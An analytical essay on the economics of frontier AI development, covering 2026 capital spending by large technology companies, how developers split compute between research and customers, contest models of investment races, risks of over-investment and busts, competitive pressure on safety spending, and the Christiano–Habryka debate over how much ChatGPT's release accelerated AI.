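Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta build much of the capacity that developers rent. Fitzgerald, a blogger who tracks their spending through their quarterly earnings calls, compares their plans for 2026 in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026):

| Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | As of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
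| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The October total is nearly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). In the third quarter alone they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year before. None of this money went to the developers as such, and it overlaps with Anthropic's commitments. Amazon pays to build a data centre and Anthropic then pays to rent it, so adding the two figures would count the same chips twice.

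The totals also include items that have little to do with frontier AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for about $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, and even cloud data centres do a lot of ordinary computing. Epoch AI also finds that frontier developers don't use most of the world's AI compute.

The companies have so far given only general guidance on spending for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four could spend a trillion dollars between them. That would be hard to pay for from their other businesses, which have covered much of the cost until now. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, was about $62 billion over the latest 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are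 a crucial report card* that Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion.

Shareholders have begun to object to spending on AI. Alphabet lost almost 13% of its market value in a day at the end of October, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Slower growth in its search business contributed to the fall, along with concern about AI spending.

The supply of computing capacity also limits developers. Microsoft lowered its spending plans for 2026 by $5 billion because capacity it expected from other companies was delayed, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) had already reported in April that even record capital expenditure across the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

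### How developers divide their compute

Developers have to divide their compute between research and serving customers. They rarely publish the split, so most figures are estimates from leaks, accounts and reported budgets.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and that research took a larger share the year before. The best recent figure for Anthropic comes from its October IPO filing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and an estimated third or less on serving customers. Epoch AI also has figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares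 in Hong Kong.

| Developer | Period | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third |
| MiniMax | First three quarters of 2025 | $142 million (79%) | $38 million (21%) |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million (95%) | $9 million (5%) |

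Z.ai had revenue of only $27 million in that half-year, so it had few customers to serve. The share of compute used to serve customers should rise as a developer's products catch on, as it did at OpenAI. At Anthropic it seems to have fallen in early 2026, even though sales were growing very fast. By Downing's figures, Anthropic spent less than $3 billion on compute to serve customers who paid it $16.3 billion, or under 20 cents for each dollar of revenue. In 2025 it had spent 60 cents. The figures for the two years come from different kinds of sources and may not use the same categories, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks. If it is even roughly right, Anthropic went in about a year from needing investors to pay for its research to being able to pay for most of its research compute from sales.

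Better figures may become available. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of its own allocation.

### From compute to capability

The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* explains that models improve predictably enough with greater size, data and compute for a company to buy some progress without a scientific breakthrough. These patterns, called scaling laws, are based on observation and could stop holding. The same chapter cites estimates that the cost of training a leading model grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, and that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train.

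That is a small part of what research costs. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much as Grok 4's training cost every four or five days. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Research budgets also pay for experiments, artificial training data, and models that the developer never releases, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

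How much faster does research go with more compute? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

"Software progress" here means better methods, so the formula leaves out the direct benefit of training a bigger model. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and compute runs the tests, so each is less useful without the other. If a developer doubles only its research compute, progress speeds up by about 37%. Increasing compute alone tenfold makes progress about 2.8 times as fast. Doubling both compute and labour doubles the speed.

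AI systems now do some of the work of AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the previous year. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and that extra compute accounts for part of the acceleration. On Tadepalli's account, the compute budget, which sales and investment fund, explains more of the acceleration, and a developer with less money would have gained less from using AI in research.

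### When customers and researchers need the same chips

In the short run, a popular product can slow research. A developer has a fixed number of chips on any given day, so using more of them to serve customers leaves fewer for experiments. Engineers who maintain the product or add features to it also have less time to work on the next model.

To estimate this effect roughly, suppose a developer has a million chips and uses half of them for research. If a successful product raises customers' needs from 500,000 chips to 600,000, that leaves 400,000 for research, a cut of 20%. By Greenblatt's formula, with the same researchers, progress slows by about 10%, so the developer loses about five weeks over a year.

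Now suppose that the product's revenue, and the investors it attracts, pay for a second million chips a year later. Serving customers still takes 60% of the total, but that leaves 800,000 chips for research, and progress is about 24% faster than it was before the launch. The developer makes up the five weeks it lost in about five months, and after that it reaches stronger models sooner than it would have without the product. The gain would be smaller if investors would have paid for some of those chips anyway, and the developer would take longer to catch up if the new chips arrived late.

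OpenAI's growth has so far outweighed this effect. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing capacity rose from the equivalent of about 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later. Half of the later figure is more than twice the earlier total, so OpenAI's researchers had much more compute than before, even though customers took a larger share of it.

Developers can also keep a product available but limit how much compute customers use. Scientific American describes usage caps on monthly plans, and chatbots that send easy questions to smaller models. But pressure from customers may increase, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it.

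Across the field, extra money at first mostly affects who gets the existing chips. SpaceX, which trains its own frontier models, now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so money from those two companies' customers and investors pays for chips that SpaceX could have used for its own research. The larger effect comes later, as manufacturers and builders catch up with the orders and the total supply of chips grows. Lenders in the $34.5 billion deal for Anthropic's chips will release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and they expect to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

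## Why rivals spend more once one of them succeeds

Sales and outside capital let a developer spend more on research, but it could also save that money or pay it out to its owners. Frontier developers mostly spend it, in large part because they are competing with each other. Economists study this kind of competition with contest models, in which firms spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize and the losers don't get their money back.

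### The simplest contest

Suppose n firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A firm that spends 30 while its rivals spend 70 between them wins 30% of the time. If a firm spends x and its rivals together spend R, its expected profit is

V · x/(x + R) − x

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. Setting the derivative to zero gives

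V · R/(x + R)² = 1

If the firms are identical, they all spend the same amount, so R = (n − 1)x and x + R = nx. Substituting these into the equation gives

spending per firm = (n − 1)V/n²

total spending = (n − 1)V/n

Each firm wins V/n on average, so after its spending it can expect a profit of V/n². For a prize worth 100:

| Firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected profit per firm |
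|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 11 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Two firms competing for the prize together spend half of its value, and five together spend four-fifths. They would all be better off if each cut its spending by 90 percent, because their chances of winning would stay the same. But a firm that made the cut alone would lose most of its chance of winning.

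In this model, a firm spends more as its rivals spend more, but only up to a point. Its best choice is to spend √(VR) − R, where V is the value of the prize and R is its rivals' total spending. This amount is largest when R is a quarter of V. With a prize of 100, the firm spends 21 against a rival that spends 9, 25 against one that spends 25, and 16 against one that spends 64. Very heavy spending by one company can therefore lead the others to spend less, whereas news that the prize is bigger makes all of them spend more.

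Rivals may therefore not fill the gap if one firm spends less. If one of two firms cut its spending from 25 to 16, the other would do best to spend 24, and total spending would fall from 50 to 40. But the chance of winning for the firm that made the cut would fall to 40%. A firm can also show commercial restraint without cutting its research budget.

### How a successful product raises the total

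A successful product raises the prize V, or at least firms' estimates of it, and can also draw in new firms, raising their number n. Suppose a firm must spend 20 to enter the contest, to hire a team and build a first model. With a prize of 100, two firms can each expect a profit of 25 before this entry cost, so both enter. A third firm would reduce each firm's expected profit to 11, so it stays out, and total spending, excluding entry costs, is 50.

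Now a hit product convinces everyone that the prize is worth 200. The two firms already in the contest would spend 100 between them. But with three firms, each could expect to win 22 more than it spends, enough to cover the cost of entry, so a third joins and total spending rises to 133. Firms think the prize has doubled, and their spending has risen to almost 2.7 times its earlier level. If they are wrong and the prize is still worth 100, the three firms together are spending 33 more than it is worth.

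V is the difference in value between winning and losing, so a rival's success can also raise it by making defeat more expensive, as ChatGPT did for Google by threatening its search business. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes cloud companies' capital expenditure as partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with model developers. Such spending may preserve a company's position without bringing in new cash.

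The model leaves out some things that would make a race milder. Entrants may force prices down, which makes winning less valuable. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) is mainly about renewable energy, but an extension of its model has competition between AI developers reduce their profit margins. The runner-up may also make a good profit, which makes losing less serious. And spending on AI produces better AI, whereas in the simple contest it only affects who wins.

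### An estimate of how much is too much

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) models a more realistic contest and fits the model to the AI industry. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published it as a working paper in July 2026. The paper estimates the size of over-investment, meaning spending above the level that would be best for society.

Firms in this model compete for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. The technology is productive, so some investment is worth making. But a firm also gains by taking revenue from its rivals, and society gains nothing from that transfer. Firms can commit money early to get a head start, and they can fund this with debt and circular financing.

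Rungcharoenkitkul sets the model's numbers from company accounts and disclosed deals, and finds that the sector invests around 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times where demand is less elastic. That makes a third of the investment excess in the first case and two-thirds in the second. If the same proportions held for the roughly $730 billion that the four largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026, the excess would be between about $240 billion and $490 billion.

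Demand is inelastic when customers buy only a little more as the price falls. Extra computing capacity then does little for them, because they already have most of what they want. It can still be worth building for a company that expects to take customers from rivals, so the gap between what firms want to spend and what is useful widens.

During Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, investors ended up with three lines between Liverpool and Leeds and three between London and Peterborough, according to a passage quoted in *A trillion-dollar game of corporate chicken*. A third line gives some passengers a better journey, but it has to take most of its income from the other two. Returns on capital fell to 3%, and by the end of the decade railway shares were 65% below their 1845 peak.

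The figure of 1.5 is the conservative baseline in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), but it depends on uncertain inputs. The paper sorts the industry's announced deals by how binding they are, and finds signed contracts mixed with letters of intent and totals that analysts and journalists have added up. It classes OpenAI's agreement to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years as a reported contract with undisclosed terms. If many of these deals shrink or fall through, firms will have invested less than the announcements suggest.

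The assumption that a few firms will take most of the revenue matters even more. It is plausible because frontier models cost so much to train. But if open-weight models stay close to the frontier and customers keep switching, there may be no dominant position to win. Companies that believed there was one could still over-invest and would be even more disappointed afterwards.

### Why a larger boom ends in a deeper bust

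Suppose a company owns AI chips worth $100 billion, owes $40 billion on them, and then earns less revenue than expected. If it is the only one in trouble, it can sell the chips to a rival for close to their full value and repay its lenders. But if demand for AI is lower than expected across the industry, its rivals are trying to sell as well, and few companies outside the industry have any use for the chips. The price might fall to $30 billion, less than the debt. That sale also lowers the value of other companies' chips, so other lenders get nervous and ask for their money back, which forces more sales.

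*The AI investment race* explains busts roughly as follows. A larger boom leaves more specialised hardware to sell at once, and losses grow with debt. The rush to commit money early also makes a bust more likely, because firms promise to spend before they know what customers want. Trouble at one firm can spread to others through their stakes in each other and their purchase agreements, especially if the sector is concentrated.

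The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the same model to compare two scenarios for companies' AI investment between 2025 and 2030. In the first, AI earns all the revenue firms expect. In the second, AI is half as productive as they expected, and investors withdraw part of their financing. The sector's net surplus, which is its revenue minus investment and debt payments, shrinks as competition pushes investment up, and it can become negative in the second scenario. The BIS adds that shortages of chips and electricity may worsen over-investment, because firms sign long-term contracts to secure capacity.

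How much revenue is enough also depends on how soon the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* suggests checking whether each year's AI revenue covers the investment divided by its useful life, plus running costs and the cost of capital. A $100 billion data centre might cost $10 billion a year to run and have investors who want an 8% annual return. It would need revenue of $38 billion a year if its equipment lasted five years ($20 billion + $10 billion + $8 billion), or about $51 billion if the equipment lasted three. A company could misjudge the equipment's life by a couple of years without anyone noticing until well into the boom.

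The BIS points to four earlier booms that followed genuine technological breakthroughs and ended in recessions: canals in the 1830s, railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. These examples show that a useful technology doesn't protect its investors, but they are weak evidence about how likely a bust is, since people tend to remember the booms that ended badly.

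### Whether a bust would slow AI research

People who want more time for safety work might welcome a bust. How much time they would gain depends partly on what happens to the equipment.

The AI boom can be compared with the telecoms boom that ended in 2001, when companies had built far more network capacity than they could sell. Their fibre-optic cable lasted for decades and could carry more data as the electronics at each end improved. Much of it still carries traffic (Arab News, *The AI bubble’s shaky math*). The original investors lost heavily, but new companies could buy the networks cheaply. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) argues that this would not happen with AI, because chips have such short useful lives that excess capacity would be obsolete before it could help new competitors.

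That seems right over a decade, but less so over the two or three years after a bust. A chip with three years of use left is still valuable to somebody who wants to train a model now. The buildings and power connections last much longer than the chips, and electricity is currently in short supply. The lack of other uses for AI chips is bad for lenders, but it also means the chips would mostly go to AI developers.

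Suppose a bust cuts a developer's research budget by 60% but also halves the price of renting chips, so the developer can rent 80% as much compute as before. Under Greenblatt's proposed formula for the speed of software progress, research slows by only about 10%, provided that the researchers stay. The drop in new chip orders has a larger effect. If the developer's research compute would have doubled in a continued boom but instead stays flat, progress is about 27% slower than it would have been.

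Lower prices would not benefit every developer. One with long contracts, like Anthropic, would have to keep paying the old rates for much of its capacity while a newcomer rented the same chips for less. Developers with profitable businesses outside AI would be better off, because they could keep paying for research after other investors had left, if their shareholders let them. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) notes that the biggest investments in this boom come directly from companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, whereas most of the money in earlier technology booms came from venture capital and growth funds.

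A bust might also affect American developers more than Chinese ones. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* argues that the Western build-out depends on investors' confidence, so disappointing demand would reduce capacity just as Chinese competition grew. It expects Chinese suppliers to export a full range of AI hardware and software at state-supported prices. American developers would then have less money and a closer rival, so a bust would not necessarily make AI development safer.

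A bust would not necessarily last. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which demand recovers quickly after a crash and sets off another rush of investment, with each boom generally larger than the one before. Because the model is theoretical, it gives no dates, but it is a reason to expect a pause of a few years rather than a permanent end to the race.

### A case for too little investment

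Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion about over-investment. They study sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch AI models by changing one line of text. Their weekly data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026.

A typical frontier version loses half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and after a year it has about 4% of that share left. Customers leave because they have found something better, even though the model works as well as before. Newer models from rival companies take about four-fifths of the lost share. The speed varies a lot by use. A frontier model's share halves in nine weeks among programmers and in seven months for role-play, but it doesn't fall at all for translation.

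Sales held up much better than these shares did, because the marketplace's total revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year. But a developer that stops improving its models still loses customers as fast as its rivals improve theirs, which gives companies a reason to keep spending even if there is no final prize.

Whether developers spend too much depends on two opposing effects. When a developer improves its model, part of its extra profit comes from customers it takes from rivals, which economists call business stealing. This encourages it to invest too much. But the improvement also gives customers some benefit they don't pay for, and because the developer earns nothing from that benefit, it may invest too little. Zhang and colleagues calculate that business stealing is three-quarters as large as this unpaid benefit.

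Suppose an improvement would earn a developer $100 million, of which $60 million would come out of its rivals' profits. By the paper's ratio, customers would gain $80 million more than they pay. The total benefit to society would be $100 million − $60 million + $80 million, or $120 million. The developer would spend up to $100 million on the improvement, so if it costs $110 million, nobody will make it, even though the benefit to society would exceed the cost.

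The two papers differ partly in how they treat rivals. Zhang and colleagues hold strategies fixed and ask what one developer's extra investment is worth if the others don't change their plans. In a race the others react, and in Rungcharoenkitkul's contest model, each firm considers its rivals' choices when deciding how much to spend.

The two models also make different assumptions about what firms compete for. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, a few positions are worth most of the money, so firms spend heavily to win one. Zhang and colleagues use a standard "logit" model of demand, in which a slightly better product wins slightly more customers and every improvement benefits the people who choose it. They also assume that developers consider only the current market when setting prices. Their data come from buyers who can switch easily, and exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and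 the developers' own consumer apps.

The two papers also study slightly different kinds of spending. Rungcharoenkitkul includes the losses when firms have to sell specialised hardware in a bust, while Zhang and colleagues study models rather than the data centres they run on. The industry could be building too many data centres while spending too little on improving its models. But research needs data centres, so it would be surprising if spending were far too high on one and far too low on the other.

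Neither comparison includes the risk of a catastrophe, and a fairly small expected harm would reverse the result in the example. If the improvement also brought dangerous capabilities closer, with an expected harm of $30 million, it would be worth $90 million to society, and a developer willing to pay $100 million would be spending too much. The case for more investment is therefore weak for anyone who thinks faster progress is dangerous, but it gives everyone else good reason to be suspicious of restraint, because customers would lose more than rivals gained.

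### How competition can cut spending on safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) why companies might spend less on safety when they compete, even if all of them would prefer not to. Testing a system and studying how people might misuse it take money and time that could go to building the next one. Safety can also make a product worse, as when a self-driving car has a speed limit. It can also mean giving up a sale, as when a company refuses to build a certain kind of facial recognition.

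Companies in most industries accept such costs because customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators step in. Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, just as they can't evaluate the software that flies an aeroplane. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, as when a car with faulty brakes injures a pedestrian.

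Suppose four more weeks of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost the developer $5 billion in lost business and damages, and other people $50 billion. The tests are worth $50 million to the developer and $550 million to everyone combined. If the nearest rival is a year behind, the delay might cost the developer $20 million in sales, so it runs the tests. If the rival is about to launch something similar, the delay might cost $200 million, and a developer that cares only about profit skips them.

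In the OpenRouter data, a frontier version's revenue share falls by about 7% a week as rivals improve. At that rate, a finished model that spends four extra weeks in testing would enter the market with a share roughly a quarter smaller than it could have had. The loss would be smaller among customers who are slow to switch, and a developer can use some of that time to make the model better as well as safer.

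Competition would not have this effect if some numbers in the example were different. If courts made the developer pay for half of the harm to others, the tests would be worth $300 million to it, and it would run them even with a rival close behind. Better information for customers would also help, because the developer would then lose more business after an accident. A large lead would help too. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that races without a finish line tend to end with one company well ahead, which then has less reason to trade safety for speed.

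Being first may also matter less than companies think. A firm that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and it knows more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. Askell and colleagues say they analyse pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also assume that companies care only about profit, though they find this implausible because employees and managers often care about how their products affect people. The factors they list as making cooperation easier, such as trust between developers, apply mainly to agreements among companies.

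In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), competition makes the race riskier because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety as more firms enter. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation, but it can make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on which side of a cutoff the industry is on. With only a few firms, extra money can lead them to spend more on both safety and speed.

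A successful product might therefore do less harm if the money it attracts goes to a few existing developers rather than many new ones. Spending on safety can also rise while its share of the total falls, since 10% of $20 billion is twice as much as 20% of $5 billion. However, the extra money doesn't replace lost time.

The University of Chicago explains that the model also allows for a race that every participant would rather avoid. Suppose that building AGI would earn the winner 20 but carries a risk of catastrophe that means an average loss of 30 for each firm, whoever builds it. Even the winner ends up 10 worse off than if nobody had built it. But a firm that stays out while others race loses the full 30, so it may as well join and try to win. A company can therefore be sincere in warning about AI while spending billions of dollars to develop it.

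## How much a single product release speeds up AI development

If a successful product leads developers to spend more, advanced AI should arrive sooner, but the difference could be days or years. The best-known attempt to estimate the effect of one release comes from a January 2023 argument between two people who worry about AI risk, in the comments on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). ChatGPT had come out less than two months earlier.

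Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 because he thought it would help with alignment. He wrote the post partly to answer critics who thought RLHF had mainly made AI more profitable.

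### The argument between Christiano and Habryka

One of those critics was Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong. He thought RLHF was more or less the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. His best guess was that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities research as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

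Christiano disagreed about the effects of RLHF and of ChatGPT's launch. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use and people had missed the progress since GPT-3, and that training it on examples of good conversations, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect. He also thought the public would soon have found out how good the models were anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, which it did in March 2023. He understood why someone might call the launch "a really destructive decision", but he didn't think it was reasonable to count $10 billion as its counterfactual effect.

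OpenAI had trained one GPT-3.5 model without RLHF and a successor with it, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which the successor was only modestly better. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in a way that other models without RLHF did not. How much RLHF helped matters for judging Christiano's research, but much less for judging the release, because OpenAI chose when to launch ChatGPT regardless of what made it popular.

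Christiano also suspected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would add up to far more than the total. If ChatGPT gets $10 billion, how much is left for the existence of OpenAI, for Google's leadership, or for the invention of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models? Habryka answered with a rough calculation:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, about $100 billion of it in startups and other new organisations and the rest inside companies such as Google and Microsoft.
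2. Investment varies by around 50% from year to year, or $100–250 billion.
3. About half of that variation depends on how well products do, which makes $50–125 billion.
4. ChatGPT's $10 billion is therefore 8–20% of the part that depends on products, which seemed plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano then pointed out an error that had made Habryka's position look weaker than it was. Independent influences combine by adding their variances, not their sizes. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, that variation can come from 100 separate influences of $10 billion each, because 100 × 10² = 100². Another commenter noted that even ordinary counterfactual effects can add up to more than the total. For example, if a company needed both of its founders, the counterfactual effect of each founder is the whole company.

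Once the total was specified, the two disagreed less than they had seemed to. An extra $10 billion is 2–5% of a $200–500 billion total, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that. He guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated that the release as a whole brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

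Habryka's own estimate was 8–16 weeks. He thought a good part of the extra money would go directly into building AGI, making each dollar three to five times as harmful as the average dollar spent on AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more. He worried most about the number of companies in the field, and about Google and Microsoft in particular, which he considered less careful than the existing AGI laboratories and likely to make regulation harder. A third commenter thought large companies might welcome rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. After UBS published its estimate of 100 million users, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

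### Converting money into time

These were guesses, but there is a simple way to check whether they are in the right range. Suppose AI spending is now A and grows by a fraction g each year, so that in t years it will be A(1 + g)^t. A release then raises spending by a fraction s, and the increase lasts. If d is the number of years by which spending is now ahead of where it would have been, then

A(1 + s)(1 + g)^t = A(1 + g)^(t + d)

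Dividing both sides by A(1 + g)^t leaves 1 + s = (1 + g)^d, so

d = ln(1 + s) / ln(1 + g)

| Lasting rise in spending | Time gained at 84% growth | Time gained at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7 weeks | 3.9 weeks |
| 5% | 4.2 weeks | 9.7 weeks |
| 10% | 8.1 weeks | 18.9 weeks |
| 20% | 15.5 weeks | 36.1 weeks |

The higher growth rate is Fitzgerald's figure for capital expenditure by the four largest technology companies in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The lower one is close to their average over the previous decade. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) reports that they spent $359 billion in 2025, up from $31 billion a decade earlier, which works out at about 28% a year. A given rise in spending gains less time when growth is fast, because spending would soon have reached the higher level anyway.

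Christiano's guess of one or two weeks for a 2–5% rise in spending is lower than the table suggests, even at 84% growth. But the table shows when spending reaches a given level, not when AI does. Greenblatt's formula for research speed gives some idea of the difference. If the extra money buys only compute, a 5% rise in spending speeds up research by about 2.2%. If compute and labour are both growing at 84% a year, that speedup equals 1.9 weeks of growth. The speedup from a 2% rise equals less than a week, which makes the range roughly the same as Christiano's.

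Habryka's figure also makes sense on his assumptions. If the money is three to five times as effective as average, a 2–5% rise in spending works like a rise of 6–25%. At 84% growth, that gains 5 to 19 weeks. The two men therefore disagree mostly about what the extra money bought. A dollar invested in a company selling a chatbot for dentists adds as much to total spending as a dollar spent on a frontier training run, and it's hard to say how much of the money after ChatGPT went to each kind of work.

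The effect also depends heavily on whether the rise in spending lasts. An extra 5% for one year equals about 2.6 weeks of spending at that year's rate. Two years later, with 84% annual growth, the industry spends 3.4 times as much, so the same sum covers only about five and a half days. That fits Christiano's guess of less than a week for a one-year increase.

The starting total is also uncertain. One commenter under Christiano's post calculated that if four big companies each invested $50 billion in AI in 2023, each would be paying for around 55,000 people and their equipment, and suggested that a combined $50 billion was more likely. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had combined capital expenditure of $150 billion in 2023. That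 figure covers more than AI, including Amazon's warehouses. Salaries and startups would add to the AI total, but the upper end of Habryka's $200–500 billion range looks too high.

If the total were only $50 billion, $10 billion would be 20% of it, enough to gain 15 weeks even at 84% growth. But the $10 billion figure would then be harder to believe, because Habryka's own method would leave $12.5 billion of variation for all products combined, and ChatGPT would have to account for four-fifths of it.

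By late 2026, the same sum would bring spending forward by much less time. The four largest technology companies plan to spend roughly $730 billion in 2026, so a product that raised their spending by $10 billion a year would bring it forward by little more than a week. To match the 5% in the table, a release would have to add about $37 billion a year, and that amount would have to grow in proportion to total spending.

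### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a release raises the level of spending but not its growth rate. If a release raised growth from 80% to 84% a year, spending would reach the level otherwise expected after four years about 7.5 weeks early, and the level expected after eight years 15 weeks early, and the gain would keep increasing. This could happen if each successful product helps to pay for the next. The faster growth could not last forever, because chips, electricity and investors' money eventually run short.

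The effect of new entrants is also hard to reconcile with a small percentage speedup. A company that enters the field because of a successful product may stay for years and make its rivals spend more. xAI, for example, was founded in mid-2023. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four companies that rent out data centres had capital expenditure of $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. ChatGPT didn't cause all of this spending. But if even one frontier developer exists only because OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did, Christiano's estimate is probably too low. Christiano himself suggested that new people entering the field might matter more than the effect on timelines.

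AI systems can also speed up AI research, so delaying the use of one model can delay later ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November 2026 that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for research on the next. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delay is longer than the wait because the rule applies to every new model, so the lost time builds up. Researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay.

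A one-time delay has a much smaller effect. The same forecasting group modelled Anthropic's decision to put off its next pre-training run by at least six weeks while other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A developer that holds back a finished product for six weeks doesn't stop training, so the direct effect should be to slow its research even less, and it might speed it up if researchers get the chips that customers would have used. Any larger effect would have to come mostly from how investors and rivals respond.

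For comparison, Christiano also guessed at the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models. He thought it put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten, and that it brought powerful AI forward by a few days. If these guesses are right, the release of ChatGPT sped up AI more than about three years of work by an unusually influential researcher, even by Christiano's low estimate of the release's effect.

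### Other causes of the boom

The $10 billion was meant to explain only part of the boom. Investors had other reasons to put money into AI, such as the predictable way models improved as they got larger. Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased total investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, which fits Microsoft's early investments in OpenAI. But Google also knew that models were improving this way, so that doesn't explain why it hurried in December 2022.

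Cheap capital doesn't explain the AI investment boom very well, although low interest rates often cause booms by making distant profits more valuable today. Wachter and Wachter think that the return investors require has, if anything, gone up. In their model, AI raises the equity premium, the extra return people want for holding shares instead of safe assets, by about three percentage points, though this figure is derived from the model rather than measured. Cheap capital should also have encouraged companies to buy other equipment, but the paper cites an estimate that American corporate equipment investment would have shrunk in late 2025 without AI.

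Rivalry between states can sustain investment even when products disappoint. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that "each company—and country" was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei, as quoted by Lifland, opposes stopping or pausing AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". These statements are good evidence of what people at the companies believed in 2026, but much weaker evidence of why Google and Microsoft spent more in 2023. Companies that want to continue developing AI also have an obvious incentive to cite competition with China.

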